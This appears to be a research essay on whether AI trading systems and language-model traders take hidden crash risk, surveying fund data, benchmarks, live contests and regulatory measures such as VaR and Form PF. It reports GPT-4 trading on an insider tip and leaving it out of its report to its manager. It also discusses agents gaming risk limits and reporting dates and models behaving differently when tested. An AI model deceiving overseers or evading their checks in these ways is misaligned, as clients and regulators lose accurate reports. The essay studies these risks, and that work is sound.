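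Portfolio Optimizer's *Combating Volatility Laundering* describes the same bias in ordinary portfolio selection. The bias becomes more dangerous when the allocator can borrow. An allocator that aims for 10% volatility and trusts the private fund's reports would take on a true volatility of about 16%.

An RL agent's vulnerability to smoothed returns depends on its reward. With the differential Sharpe ratio and the running averages from the earlier example held fixed, a 20% loss followed by two flat months gives a total reward of −38.4. If the fund instead reports the loss over the three months as 10%, 6% and 4%, the total is −22.9, so smoothing removes about 40% of the penalty. The total for a profit reward is the same in both cases, and the total for a log-wealth reward is nearly the same.

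An agent rewarded for profit could also exploit the delay. After a 20% fall in true value, the fund in the example has reported only half the loss. If a simulator lets the agent trade freely at stated values, the agent can sell before the rest of the loss is reported. After a rise, it can buy before the rest of the gain is reported. It could learn to do this from listed prices alone, and would show large profits with little risk in the simulator. In a real semi-liquid fund, it would have to queue to sell alongside other investors who had noticed the same opportunity.

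## Do funds run or labelled as AI carry hidden tail risk?

The available records don't show whether AI-run funds carry hidden tail risk. As a group, AI hedge funds have not behaved like sellers of crash insurance, but an average over a dozen or so funds can hide a large exposure in one of them. Few funds seem to let AI choose their positions at all.

### How much money AI systems direct

A fund can use AI to produce signals, choose its portfolio or execute trades. If a model only supplies signals, such as forecasts or summaries of company reports, a person still chooses the positions. If it only executes trades, for example by splitting a large order into small ones, it has little influence on what the fund holds. The hypothesis mainly concerns systems that choose the portfolio, because they determine which risks the fund takes and the size of those risks.

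The most detailed count for Europe is in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. ESMA searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds and found 145 funds that said they used AI or machine learning to invest. The 106 still on the market in early 2024 managed just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the money in the EU's standard retail funds. AI appeared to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the 145 funds, and these held about 5% of the group's assets, or roughly €650 million.

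In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025) counted American hedge funds as AI-driven if their strategy descriptions mentioned using AI techniques to predict prices and generate trading signals. These funds managed about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1% of American hedge fund assets, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). By comparison, exchange-traded funds that openly sell equity volatility hold more than $80 billion.

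Thompson reports in Hedgeweek (2026) that most strategies marketed as autonomous operate within tight limits and that people can still intervene.

In April 2026 Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and that the Bank would repeat its survey of firms' AI use this year. Her assessment concerned the whole system, so it does not rule out severe tail risk at a few funds.

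All these counts are probably too low. ESMA cites a survey in which 54% of asset managers said they used AI in their investment strategies or research, although only 14% considered it a key part of their process. ESMA concludes that managers mostly leave AI out of their investor documents. Firms that trade only their own money have no outside investors to inform, so they would not appear in these counts.

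### What average returns can show

Most studies of AI funds compare their average returns with those of other funds. *Man versus machine* (Grobys, Kolari and Niang, 2022), a peer-reviewed study, sorted hedge funds by level of automation. It used labels from the commercial database Preqin and classed 36 of 826 funds as AI funds, according to a summary by Such Science.

| Study | How the researchers identified AI funds | Average returns of AI funds |
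|---|---|---|
| ESMA | Statements in fund documents | No significant difference from other funds after costs, 2021–2024 |
| Chen, Sialm and Xu | Descriptions of hedge fund strategies | About 0.5 points a month higher before 2017, no clear difference since |
| Grobys and colleagues | Labels in a database | At least 0.5 points a month higher than human-run hedge funds, 2006–2021 |

Average returns are a poor guide to tail risk, because selling crash insurance raises the average until a crash comes. ESMA's comparison is also too imprecise to detect a modest premium for bearing crash risk. AI share funds had an average alpha of −0.37% a quarter after costs, compared with −0.35% for other share funds. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to +0.19 percentage points a quarter, so the AI funds could have earned an extra 0.75 points a year from crash risk without the test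 detecting it.

AI hedge funds may have succeeded early on because they had skill that competitors later copied, or because they earned premiums for a risk that had not yet led to losses. Chen, Sialm and Xu's results fit a gradual decline in the funds' monthly advantage, of about 0.06 points each year. That looks more like competition, since a crash would have removed the advantage suddenly.

*Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (Chen and Ren, 2021) found that AI mutual funds beat similar funds run by people but did not beat the market. The sample covered only 26 months, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. The AI funds traded less and were somewhat more concentrated, holding an average of 149 stocks compared with 197 for the funds run by people. They also avoided the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners early and hold on to losers. This is weak evidence that they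 weren't adding to losing positions, which is one way to acquire negative skew without options.

Some of the strongest results concern people who use AI as a tool. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3–5 percentage points a year higher than those that did not. The researchers attribute this partly to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies. If people still choose the positions at these funds, any hidden tail risk would come mainly from their decisions.

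### Low correlation in ordinary months

If AI funds have all learned to sell the same crash insurance, their returns should be correlated. Chen, Sialm and Xu found an average correlation of 0.021 between pairs of AI funds, compared with 0.124 between other funds with the same type of strategy. They conclude that AI funds do not crowd into similar trades. However, an August 2025 version of the paper reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did, so the result seems to depend heavily on the method or the sample.

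Even the lower figure would not rule out a shared crash. In Lo's common-shock model, a shock as large as in the earlier example, with a probability of about 0.2% a month, would produce a long-run correlation of 0.021, but the correlation would jump to 0.91 when the shock arrived. Nothing suggests that AI funds fit this model.

### The Eurekahedge index

The best-known record of AI hedge funds is an index from Eurekahedge, a data company, that takes the simple average of around 15 funds' returns. It starts at the end of 2009, so it doesn't cover the 2008 financial crisis. Gravrand (2017), in *Eurekahedge*, reports that AI funds beat the average hedge fund in every year from 2011 to 2016 except 2012.

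After this good run, the index fell 7.3% in February 2018, when volatility spiked and XIV collapsed. Bloomberg's *Robot takeover stalls in worst slump for AI funds on record* (2018) compares this with a 2.4% loss for a broader hedge fund index. In March 2020, by contrast, the AI index gained 3.45% (Finadium's *Eurekahedge*, 2020), while hedge funds in general lost 4.40% (Hedge Fund Alpha, 2020). The AI index lost 3.38% in January 2021, when small investors drove up GameStop and other shares that hedge funds had shorted. Kahn's *The ‘stonks’ market caught the A.I. algorithms off guard, too* (2021) reports that this was the worst result of any hedge fund strategy that Eurekahedge tracked.

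| Month | AI index | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | −7.3% | −2.4% (hedge funds) |
| March 2020 | +3.45% | −4.40% (hedge funds) |
| January 2021 | −3.38% | −1.11% (S&P 500) |

February 2018 seems at first to fit the hypothesis, because a record loss followed years of good returns. Nigol Koulajian, the investment chief of a quant fund, told Bloomberg that managers had probably grown complacent after optimising their models for a calm, rising market, which is close to the peso problem.

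The gain in March 2020 is strong evidence that these funds were not mostly selling crash insurance. World shares fell about 14% that month. Cboe's put-selling strategy has a beta of about 0.6, so it should lose about 8% in such a market, and a seller using leverage would lose more.

Trend following explains both months better. JPMorgan calculated that the correlation between the AI funds and trend-following funds had risen to about 80% in the year before the 2018 loss. A trend follower loses when a rising market suddenly reverses, but it can profit from a longer decline. The index's funds may therefore have been vulnerable to sudden reversals without a put seller's exposure to a long crash.

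An average can still hide large losses at individual funds. Kahn reports that most of the 16 funds in the index were flat or slightly down in January 2021, while a few had double-digit losses. If 12 had broken even, the other four would have lost an average of 13.5%. If one fund had lost half its money while the rest broke even, the index would have fallen by only 3.1%.

The published history of the index is also inconsistent. Kahn describes the 3.38% loss in January 2021 as the worst month since the index began, but Bloomberg had reported a loss more than twice as large for February 2018. Either Kahn was wrong or Eurekahedge had revised the earlier figure. Eurekahedge does revise its figures. Finadium's *AI hedge funds up 1.4% in December, Crypto funds down 6%* gives the index's loss for 2018 as 3.68%, while a later Finadium report gives 5.26%. Investors therefore can't rely on press reports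 to identify the index's worst month.

### Exchange-traded funds and later shocks

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) have more transparent records because their shares trade daily at public prices. In *AI Caramba*, the columnist Jason Zweig quotes an answer from Anthropic's Claude that lists AIEQ among the main ETFs that use AI to choose shares. He points out that the answer omitted several others, so even compiling a list of such funds is difficult.

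CFA Institute notes that AI-run ETFs generally have to buy shares and cannot short them. AIEQ could therefore concentrate on risky companies, but a fund of this kind can't sell naked puts or run a carry trade. If it falls 30% along with the market, that is the ordinary risk of owning shares, which its investors already know about. A fall much larger than its past beta implies would be more worrying.

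The main complaint about these funds has been missed gains. At least 13 ETFs were managed by AI in September 2025, and almost all had trailed the market that year, according to The Daily Upside's *AI-Run ETFs Keep Missing the Mark*. They had mostly invested too little in AI companies. The Eurekahedge index has also trailed the market, returning an average of 9.8% a year over roughly 15 years, compared with 13.7% for the S&P 500, according to Financial News' *Some hedge funds thought AI would help them beat the market*. Low returns give investors less reason to suspect that a fund is earning a large premium for taking hidden tail risk, though they don't make the fund safe.

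Research on average returns reveals little about how funds fare in particular shocks. ESMA's return data run from mid-2021 to June 2024, so they include the market falls of 2022 but not those of August 2024 or April 2025. Monthly returns would reveal little about August 2024 anyway, because share prices recovered within days. A leveraged fund could have nearly failed on Monday 5 August and still reported a normal month.

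In news reports on 2026, "AI trades" usually means buying shares in AI companies rather than trades made by AI. Hedgeweek's *Crowded AI trades hit hedge funds as quant and stockpickers cut risk* reports an average loss of 2.2% at funds run by human stock pickers who held such shares. It also covers losses at quant funds, many of which follow fixed rules.

### False labels and missing funds

Some managers exaggerate their use of AI to attract clients, which is known as AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers with making false and misleading statements about their use of AI. ESMA considers AI washing a contained problem among EU funds. But about a third of the funds that mentioned AI in their documents also had it in their name, and AI mainly drove the strategy in only about half of those. Studies that rely on labels therefore count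 some human decisions as AI decisions. Their comparison groups probably also contain funds that use AI without mentioning it, which would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

Voluntary reporting is a more serious problem for research on tail risk. CFA Institute warns that hedge funds tend to join an index after good returns and may stop reporting after bad ones. Suppose an index starts with 16 funds that all sell crash insurance, and each has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year. If the funds that collapse never report their final month, about six of the 16 will have failed after ten years, but the index will show no crash. Regulators' surveys can have a similar weakness. ESMA and national authorities asked firms about their use of AI in the summer of 2025, but participation was voluntary. According to slides published by AFG (2026), the French asset managers' association,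 the sample may be biased.

The records are also short for judging tail risk. AI funds held very little money between 2008 and 2012, and the techniques have changed so much that results from 2015 may not apply to a fund that uses a language model today. Past losses can understate current exposure if funds have since borrowed more. Hedge funds in general have significantly increased their leverage in share markets, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), though this does not show whether AI-run funds have done the same.

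Even if every fund reported honestly, these studies could not link tail risk to the reward that a fund's system learned to increase, because they classify funds by whether they use AI. A crash loss at an AI fund could come from a Sharpe-like reward, a human manager's choice of strategy or ordinary market risk. To tell these apart, a researcher would need the fund's positions and its training objective, which managers have strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

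## How much risk do language models take when they trade?

Fund managers mostly keep their systems' objectives secret, but anyone can give a language model a trading task and watch what it does. An RL trader learns its goal from a reward before it starts work. A general-purpose language model gets its goal from a prompt, and brings habits from human writing and from training on other tasks. A loss doesn't change its weights, so it affects the next trade only through the text the model reads. (Developers can also train a language model on trading results, as Xie and Liu did with their options agent.)

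The wording of the prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. In pilot runs for *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agents prompted to have a low risk tolerance rarely traded, so the experiment did not include them. An agent might also gradually stop following its persona during a long run. *THEATRON* (2026) is a benchmark for this, with personas that include loss-averse and herd-following traders.

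### Choosing between a gamble and a sure payment

Economists measure attitudes to risk by offering people a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure payment they find as attractive as the gamble. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models. In its basic test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, which is cautious. GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which counts as neutral on the test's scale.

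The likely reason is that newer models calculate each option's average payoff and pick the larger. Older models also came closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them reason first or showed them all the offers together, both of which make the calculation easier.

Models are not always this neutral about risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a guaranteed amount about 10% below a gamble's average payoff when that average was $10, and 24% below it when the average was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Some models were also more careful with other people's money. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it valued as much as the gamble, was 9.60 tokens when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was the same in both cases.

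In one scenario, the model managed teachers' pensions and had to choose between a certain return and a fund with equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to risk-neutral in most other scenarios, became strongly risk-averse. In one run, Claude Opus 5 chose a certain 6% over the gamble's average of 7% because a shortfall would hurt people who could not easily replan their retirement. Opus 5 was also the least predictable of the four frontier models in the stability tests. Its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens when it saw all the offers together instead of separately.

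Language models seem to show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated how heavily nine models weigh a loss relative to an equal gain and found values from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means equal weight.

These findings do not show that models avoid crash risk. Mikaelson and colleagues used only 50/50 gambles, and they point out that rare, extreme outcomes need separate study. A model that maximises expected value should sell crash insurance whenever it is overpriced.

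A model has to know the odds of a crash to tell whether crash insurance is overpriced. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares lotteries with stated odds and lotteries that models know only from samples of 20 or 100 outcomes. A crash with a 2% probability would be missing from 67% of the smaller samples and 13% of the larger ones. A model that averaged a sample with no crash in it would make the peso-problem error even if its arithmetic were correct.

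### Chasing losses and sizing bets

A trader who raises the stakes after losing can turn a modest gamble into a ruinous one. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested for this habit in six models that are now old and mostly small. Each model started with $100 to bet on a slot machine and could stop at any time. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a player lost 10% of each bet on average, and the best decision was not to play.

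With the bet fixed at $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%. After a single loss, models with variable bets increased the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10% because the balance had shrunk.

A further test on Llama 3.1 8B separated the effect of being able to change the bet from the effect of its size. With a $70 limit on each bet, 5% of games ended in bankruptcy when the model had to keep the stake it first chose, compared with 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. Some of this gap arose because the model often never placed a bet when its stake was fixed.

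The prompt also affected risk-taking in a related investment game. Asking the models to set their own profit target increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and they often raised the target as they played. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on recent models. In *KellyBench*, they had five of these models bet on a full season of English Premier League football. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and could build its own forecasting system from historical data. The task was to maximise long-run growth, and each model played the season five times.

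| Model | Average return | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7% | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% | 178 |

The models lost mainly because their forecasts were worse than the bookmakers', but poor bet sizing made the losses larger. The Kelly criterion gives the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth,

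f = (rp − (1 − p))/r,

where p is the probability of winning and r is the profit per pound staked. At even odds, a bettor who believes that p is 55% should stake 10%. If p is really 50%, the typical bettor who follows this advice will lose about 63% of their money over 200 bets. Cautious bettors therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, in case their estimates are wrong.

Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, but in 7 of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it but never used it. One Kimi run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. Six runs ended with no money left.

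The two strongest models sometimes reduced their bets instead of chasing losses. One Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses, and one GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it could not beat the market. This suggests that more capable models manage risk better, but five runs per model over the same season are weak evidence.

### Simulated markets and options

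In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) let agents built on 14 language models trade a single share with each other. Dividends and a guaranteed buyout made the share worth exactly 14 units throughout, so any lasting departure from that price was a bubble or a slump. The agents expected recent price moves to continue. Unlike the AI mutual funds in Chen and Ren's study, they also showed the disposition effect, which means they sold winners early and held on to losers. This tends to give a trader's returns a mild negative skew.

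During bubbles, agents wrote in their notes that they were chasing momentum or riding the bubble. Prompts that discouraged such biases made bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. The agents could not borrow or short the share, so the experiment shows that they tended to speculate but not how much leverage they would have used.

The most relevant simulation is *LiveOption* (2026), by Luo, Li and colleagues, because its agents could trade options. It tested eight models on market data from 2025. When the models had to hedge a holding of shares, seven of the eight reduced the average maximum drawdown, by between 1.5 and 9.2 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the most protection and gave up the most return, earning 13.7 points less than an investor who just held the shares. Each model made between 233 and 807 option trades.

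In another task, the models traded options that expired the same day. Every model lost money in more than half of its 102 sessions, and average returns ranged from −0.73% to +0.14% a session. Across this task and a third one, on company earnings announcements, the models had 38 unusually large gains and 5 unusually large losses. The passage of time also cost every model money in both tasks, as it does for traders who mostly buy options, whereas a put seller would have earned money from it.

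When these models had a choice, they tended to avoid selling crash insurance. That is evidence against a built-in bias towards selling it, but Luo and colleagues did not ask the models for a high Sharpe ratio. A developer who tried many prompts and kept the one with the smoothest returns might still end up with a model that sells crash insurance.

An agent's risk also depends on the information it receives. When Luo and colleagues ran the same-day task without showing three models their current positions and balances, the models' average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%.

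### Live contests

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research lab Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency perpetuals (futures with no expiry date), and nobody could intervene, according to *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026).

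The season ended in November 2025 after just over two weeks. The balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* show that Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek 5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices, while Claude rarely did. A final balance doesn't show how much a model borrowed, how concentrated its positions were or how close it came to ruin during the season, so Qwen's win isn't evidence that it took less risk than the others.

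A second contest, on American technology shares, also lasted two weeks. Only Grok 4.2 made money, according to 80eight's blog post *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests that such contests may be short because the models mostly lose.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) reports drawdowns for models trading on real prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens. Claude Opus 4.5 made the most trades, 886, and had a maximum drawdown of 25.9%. The two lowest-ranked models had drawdowns of 30.8%. Infrequent trading did not protect a model that took larger individual positions.

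Two weeks of profit is almost no evidence of skill. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from two weeks has a standard error of about 5. If six traders with no skill made independent bets, the best of them would average a Sharpe ratio of about 6.5. Two weeks of profit is even weaker evidence about tail risk. If a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, a seller of crash insurance has a 99.8% chance of getting through a two-week contest without one.

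Repeating a trading test helps account for luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through a rally, a bear market and a crash in American shares. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run had a significant alpha, and exposure to the market and to common investment styles typically explained 78% of the return.

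Choosing a strategy in advance did not help models beat the market either. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), by Qian, Jiang and colleagues, nine frontier models designed strategies for Chinese shares using feedback from 2022 and 2023, then had to use them unchanged in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but none of the nine beat an equal holding of every share.

Agents can already take much riskier positions than most of these tests allow. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 options-trading systems for language models and found that 13 could take positions with unlimited losses and 17 could trade without a human approving the order.

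### Insider trading under pressure

A model might understand a risk and still not report it. The best-known evidence of a trading model hiding something comes from a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager at a fictional firm under pressure to perform. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes how GPT-4 received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to its manager, though nobody had told it to lie.

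GPT-4 was much more likely to make the trade under permissive or profit-oriented prompts than under prompts that strongly discouraged it, even though the opportunity and the pressure were the same.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that the experiment doesn't show a model forming its own aim to deceive. In its account, GPT-4 was continuing a story that the researchers had set up, and each evasive step it wrote became part of the text shaping the next. This is a fair objection to claims about GPT-4's motives, but a client would receive the same misleading report whether the model intended to deceive or was only continuing the story.

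GPT-4 is several generations old, so its behaviour here is weak evidence about current models, whose rates of cheating on ordinary tasks differ widely. The case also differs from hidden tail risk because insider trading is illegal, which gives a model that knows the law a reason to hide what it did. A model that sells puts, which is legal, could leave the crash risk out of a report just because nobody had asked about it.

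### A test with a hidden crash

None of these studies tests whether a model, given a strategy with a high Sharpe ratio and a hidden risk of a crash, would recognise the risk and tell the client. *LiveOption* measures which options models trade. *TraderBench* (2026) scores their options calculations and their reasoning about risk management, which tests some of the knowledge needed to recognise the risk but not whether a model would mention it unprompted.

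Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could show the model two funds with identical monthly returns. The first sells puts with no protection. The second sells put spreads, which cap the loss, and sells enough of them to earn the same amount. If the record covers only months in which every put expired worthless, the funds have the same Sharpe ratio but very different exposure to a crash. In Wang and Saxena's example, a spread can lose at most $400 per contract, while the same put without protection can lose $9,900.

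One group of runs would show the model only the funds' returns, and the right response would be to ask what the funds hold. A second group would also show the positions. The researcher should invent the funds and the market, because a model may have read about Capital Decimation Partners and could recognise the trick without understanding it. Some cases should involve a seller with full collateral and an informed client, so that a model can't score well by warning about everything.

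The next step would be to let the protected fund earn slightly less, as it normally would, and tell the model in some runs to seek the highest Sharpe ratio and in others to look after a client's savings. If the model chose the unprotected fund far more often under the first prompt, that would be direct evidence that asking for a high Sharpe ratio leads a language model to take hidden tail risk. Just under 400 runs with each prompt would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often it chose the unprotected fund.

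Finally, the model would write a report to the client, with and without pressure from a manager. In a separate conversation, the researcher would ask the same model what the fund would lose if the market fell 20%. The answer would show whether a model that left this loss out of its report had misunderstood the position or had understood the risk and failed to disclose it. A developer would need a different remedy for each problem.

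## Which risks do regulators fail to measure, and can AI exploit the gaps?

A model that leaves a crash loss out of its report to a client might also leave it out of a report to a regulator. But many of the reports that regulators rely on would not show the loss even if the firm completed them honestly, because they contain summary measures such as VaR. A trading system that maximises profit within a limit on such a measure can earn more by taking risks that the measure misses.

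### What supervisors see

Bank regulators set a minimum for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. From the late 1990s, large banks could base their capital for trading losses on their own estimates of VaR, in this case the ten-day loss they should exceed only 1% of the time. A newer international standard, which countries are adopting at different speeds, instead uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, measured for a period of market stress.

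Supervisors still check a bank's model by counting the days on which its losses exceeded VaR. A bank with three such days in a year passes, whether its losses on those days were slightly more than VaR or ten times as much.

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a specified scenario, such as a 20% fall in share prices. The test doesn't require an estimate of how likely a crash is, but the result can depend heavily on the scenario. Suppose a bank has sold puts with strikes 20% below the market. If the test counts only what the bank would owe at expiry, a 20% fall would show no loss, but a 30% fall would show a loss of 10% of the starting share price on each put. A better test would revalue the puts immediately after the fall, when their price would have jumped.

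Most hedge funds have no capital requirement, so supervisors depend on what the funds report. In the United States, the main source is Form PF, a confidential report that regulators introduced in 2011. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (Flood and Monin, 2016) traces the concern behind it to 1998, when the highly leveraged fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed and 14 of its creditors and trading partners put in $3.6 billion. Hall noted in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech on AI and financial stability, that LTCM's VaR calculations had left out data from volatile periods such as 1987.

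Form PF mostly contains totals by asset type, not individual positions, and some funds do not report a VaR. Firms that trade only their own money do not file the form.

### How a VaR limit can increase losses

Suppose a fund has $100 million in a share index. In 95% of periods the index gains 1%, in 4.5% it falls 10%, and in 0.5% it crashes by 30%. The fund's 99% VaR is $10 million, because it loses more than that only in the crash. Its risk manager now sets a VaR limit of $5 million.

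The fund could sell half its shares, or it could keep them all and buy protection that pays $5 million whenever the index falls 10% or more. At fair prices, the protection costs $250,000. The fund can raise that amount by selling puts on $250 million of the index, with strikes 10% below the market. It owes nothing on these puts after a 10% fall, but it owes $50 million in the crash.

| Result, $ million | All shares, no options | Half the shares | All shares with options |
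|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period (95%) | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 10% fall (4.5%) | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 30% crash (0.5%) | −30 | −15 | −75 |
| Average profit | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 14 | 7 | 19 |

Both changes satisfy the limit. The options keep the full average profit, but they make the loss in a crash five times as large as it would be after selling half the shares. An agent rewarded for profit should therefore choose the options.

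A reward based on the Sharpe ratio would discourage this trade if it were calculated from the true odds, because the ratio per period is 0.11 for the shares alone and 0.06 with the options. But if each period is a month, a five-year record has a 74% chance of containing no crash, and over periods without a crash the ratio is 0.22 for the shares alone and 0.58 with the options.

The economist Jón Daníelsson described a trade of this kind in a 2002 critique of VaR. Basak and Shapiro had proved a more general result in 2001. In their model, investors with a VaR limit often hold more risky assets than investors without one, and lose more when losses occur. Insurance against the worst outcomes costs the most relative to their probability, so an investor who only has to meet a VaR limit insures against moderate losses but not the worst ones.

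Expected shortfall reveals the risk of the trade in the table, but it also has gaps. It weights each loss by its probability, so a $1 billion loss with a probability of one in 10,000 adds only about $4 million to the figure. It also depends on which losses appear in the data. If a bank's data contained no fall larger than 10%, the position with options would have an expected shortfall of $5 million, half that of the shares alone. Banks must use data from a stressed period, but this helps only if the next crash resembles that period.

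### Hedge funds that look identical on paper

Flood and Monin, who worked at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, studied how precisely Form PF measures risk. The filings are confidential, so they simulated hedge funds and calculated what each would report.

Each fund had a portfolio of shares and one of options. It used a statistical model to choose which shares to buy and which to short, in equal amounts. In the options portfolio, it sold straddles, which lose money after a large price move in either direction. The positions were then resized until every fund would file an identical form. Any VaR the funds reported matched to 0.01% of the fund's value.

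Flood and Monin calculated each fund's actual risk from its positions, using several versions of VaR and expected shortfall. The table scales their average results to a median fund whose measured risk is 10% of its value.

| Simulated funds with identical forms | Median fund | Riskiest fund |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and options, VaR reported | 10% | 14% |
| Shares only, VaR not reported | 10% | 24% |
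| Shares and options, VaR not reported | 10% | 64% |

Without a reported VaR, a regulator could not tell a fund with typical risk from one with more than six times as much. Reporting VaR removed most of this difference, so even a flawed measure is much better than none. But the study probably understates how much crash losses can differ, because it also measured actual risk with VaR and expected shortfall. In the earlier example, two positions with the same VaR lose $15 million and $75 million in a crash.

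These results show how much risk a filing can conceal, but they don't measure how much real funds conceal. They come from two textbook strategies, and others could produce wider or narrower ranges.

### Optimisation and evasion

An agent can end up in one of these gaps without knowing that regulators exist. Suppose it maximises a reward r while keeping a measured risk m below a limit. At the best permitted position, every exposure x that the agent can freely adjust satisfies

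∂r/∂x = λ ∂m/∂x,

where λ is the same constant for all of them. In words, a little more of any exposure must add to the reward in proportion to what it adds to measured risk. If an exposure adds nothing to measured risk, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent keeps increasing that exposure until the reward stops rising. If selling crash insurance brings in a steady premium, the reward may keep rising until the agent runs out of collateral.

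A firm can produce the same result just by discarding agents that exceed the VaR limit. Suppose it trains 100 agents, and ten of them sell crash insurance, a risk that VaR does not detect. If half of the other 90 exceed the limit and the firm discards them, the share of insurance sellers rises from 10% to 18%.

For evasion to be deliberate, the system would have to know what the regulator is trying to prevent and choose a position because the regulator will not see it. A language model could conceivably do this, since its training data may include the rules and the reasons for them. GPT-4's omission of an insider tip from its report to a manager resembled deliberate evasion, whatever the cause.

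An experiment could in principle distinguish a system that deliberately evades regulators from one that only optimises its reward. A researcher would tell the system in some runs that a regulator can see its positions and in others that nobody can, without changing the reward or the limits. A reward optimiser should trade the same way in both cases, while an evader would take more risk when it believed nobody was watching. Trading patterns alone are less informative. If a developer penalises an agent's exposure only on reporting dates, the agent will learn to cut its positions just before each date and rebuild them afterwards, which looks like evasion but requires no knowledge of the regulator.

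When regulators improve a measure, an optimiser will find the next gap only after someone retrains it under the new limit, but a system that understands what the regulator wants to prevent could move to another gap immediately.

### What worries central banks

Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said of specification gaming in his 2024 speech that "whatever measure is specified in the reward function is targeted."

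His example was an imaginary agent called Flo, which makes money by predicting other traders' orders. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so act to make a shock worse. This tendency could remain invisible on ordinary days.

Unlike a put seller, Flo gains in a crash. VaR, expected shortfall and a stress test of Flo's own portfolio could all show little risk, because the losses would fall on other investors. Hall therefore wants stress tests to examine how an agent reacts to a shock, as well as how much it would lose. He wants firms to repeat the tests, because an agent that keeps learning can change. He also wants them to search for scenarios that trigger bad behaviour, because small changes in prices could make a neural network switch abruptly from buying to selling.

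Such tests work only if the agent behaves normally during them. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

Hall also suggests training agents to follow regulators' rule books, much as Anthropic trains language models on a written constitution. He adds that firms would need to check whether an agent values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. Such training could help prevent market manipulation, but it would do little about hidden tail risk, because a fund that sells crash insurance within its limits breaks no rule.

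In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). He said that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators. The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was using simulations to study risks such as herding, according to *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

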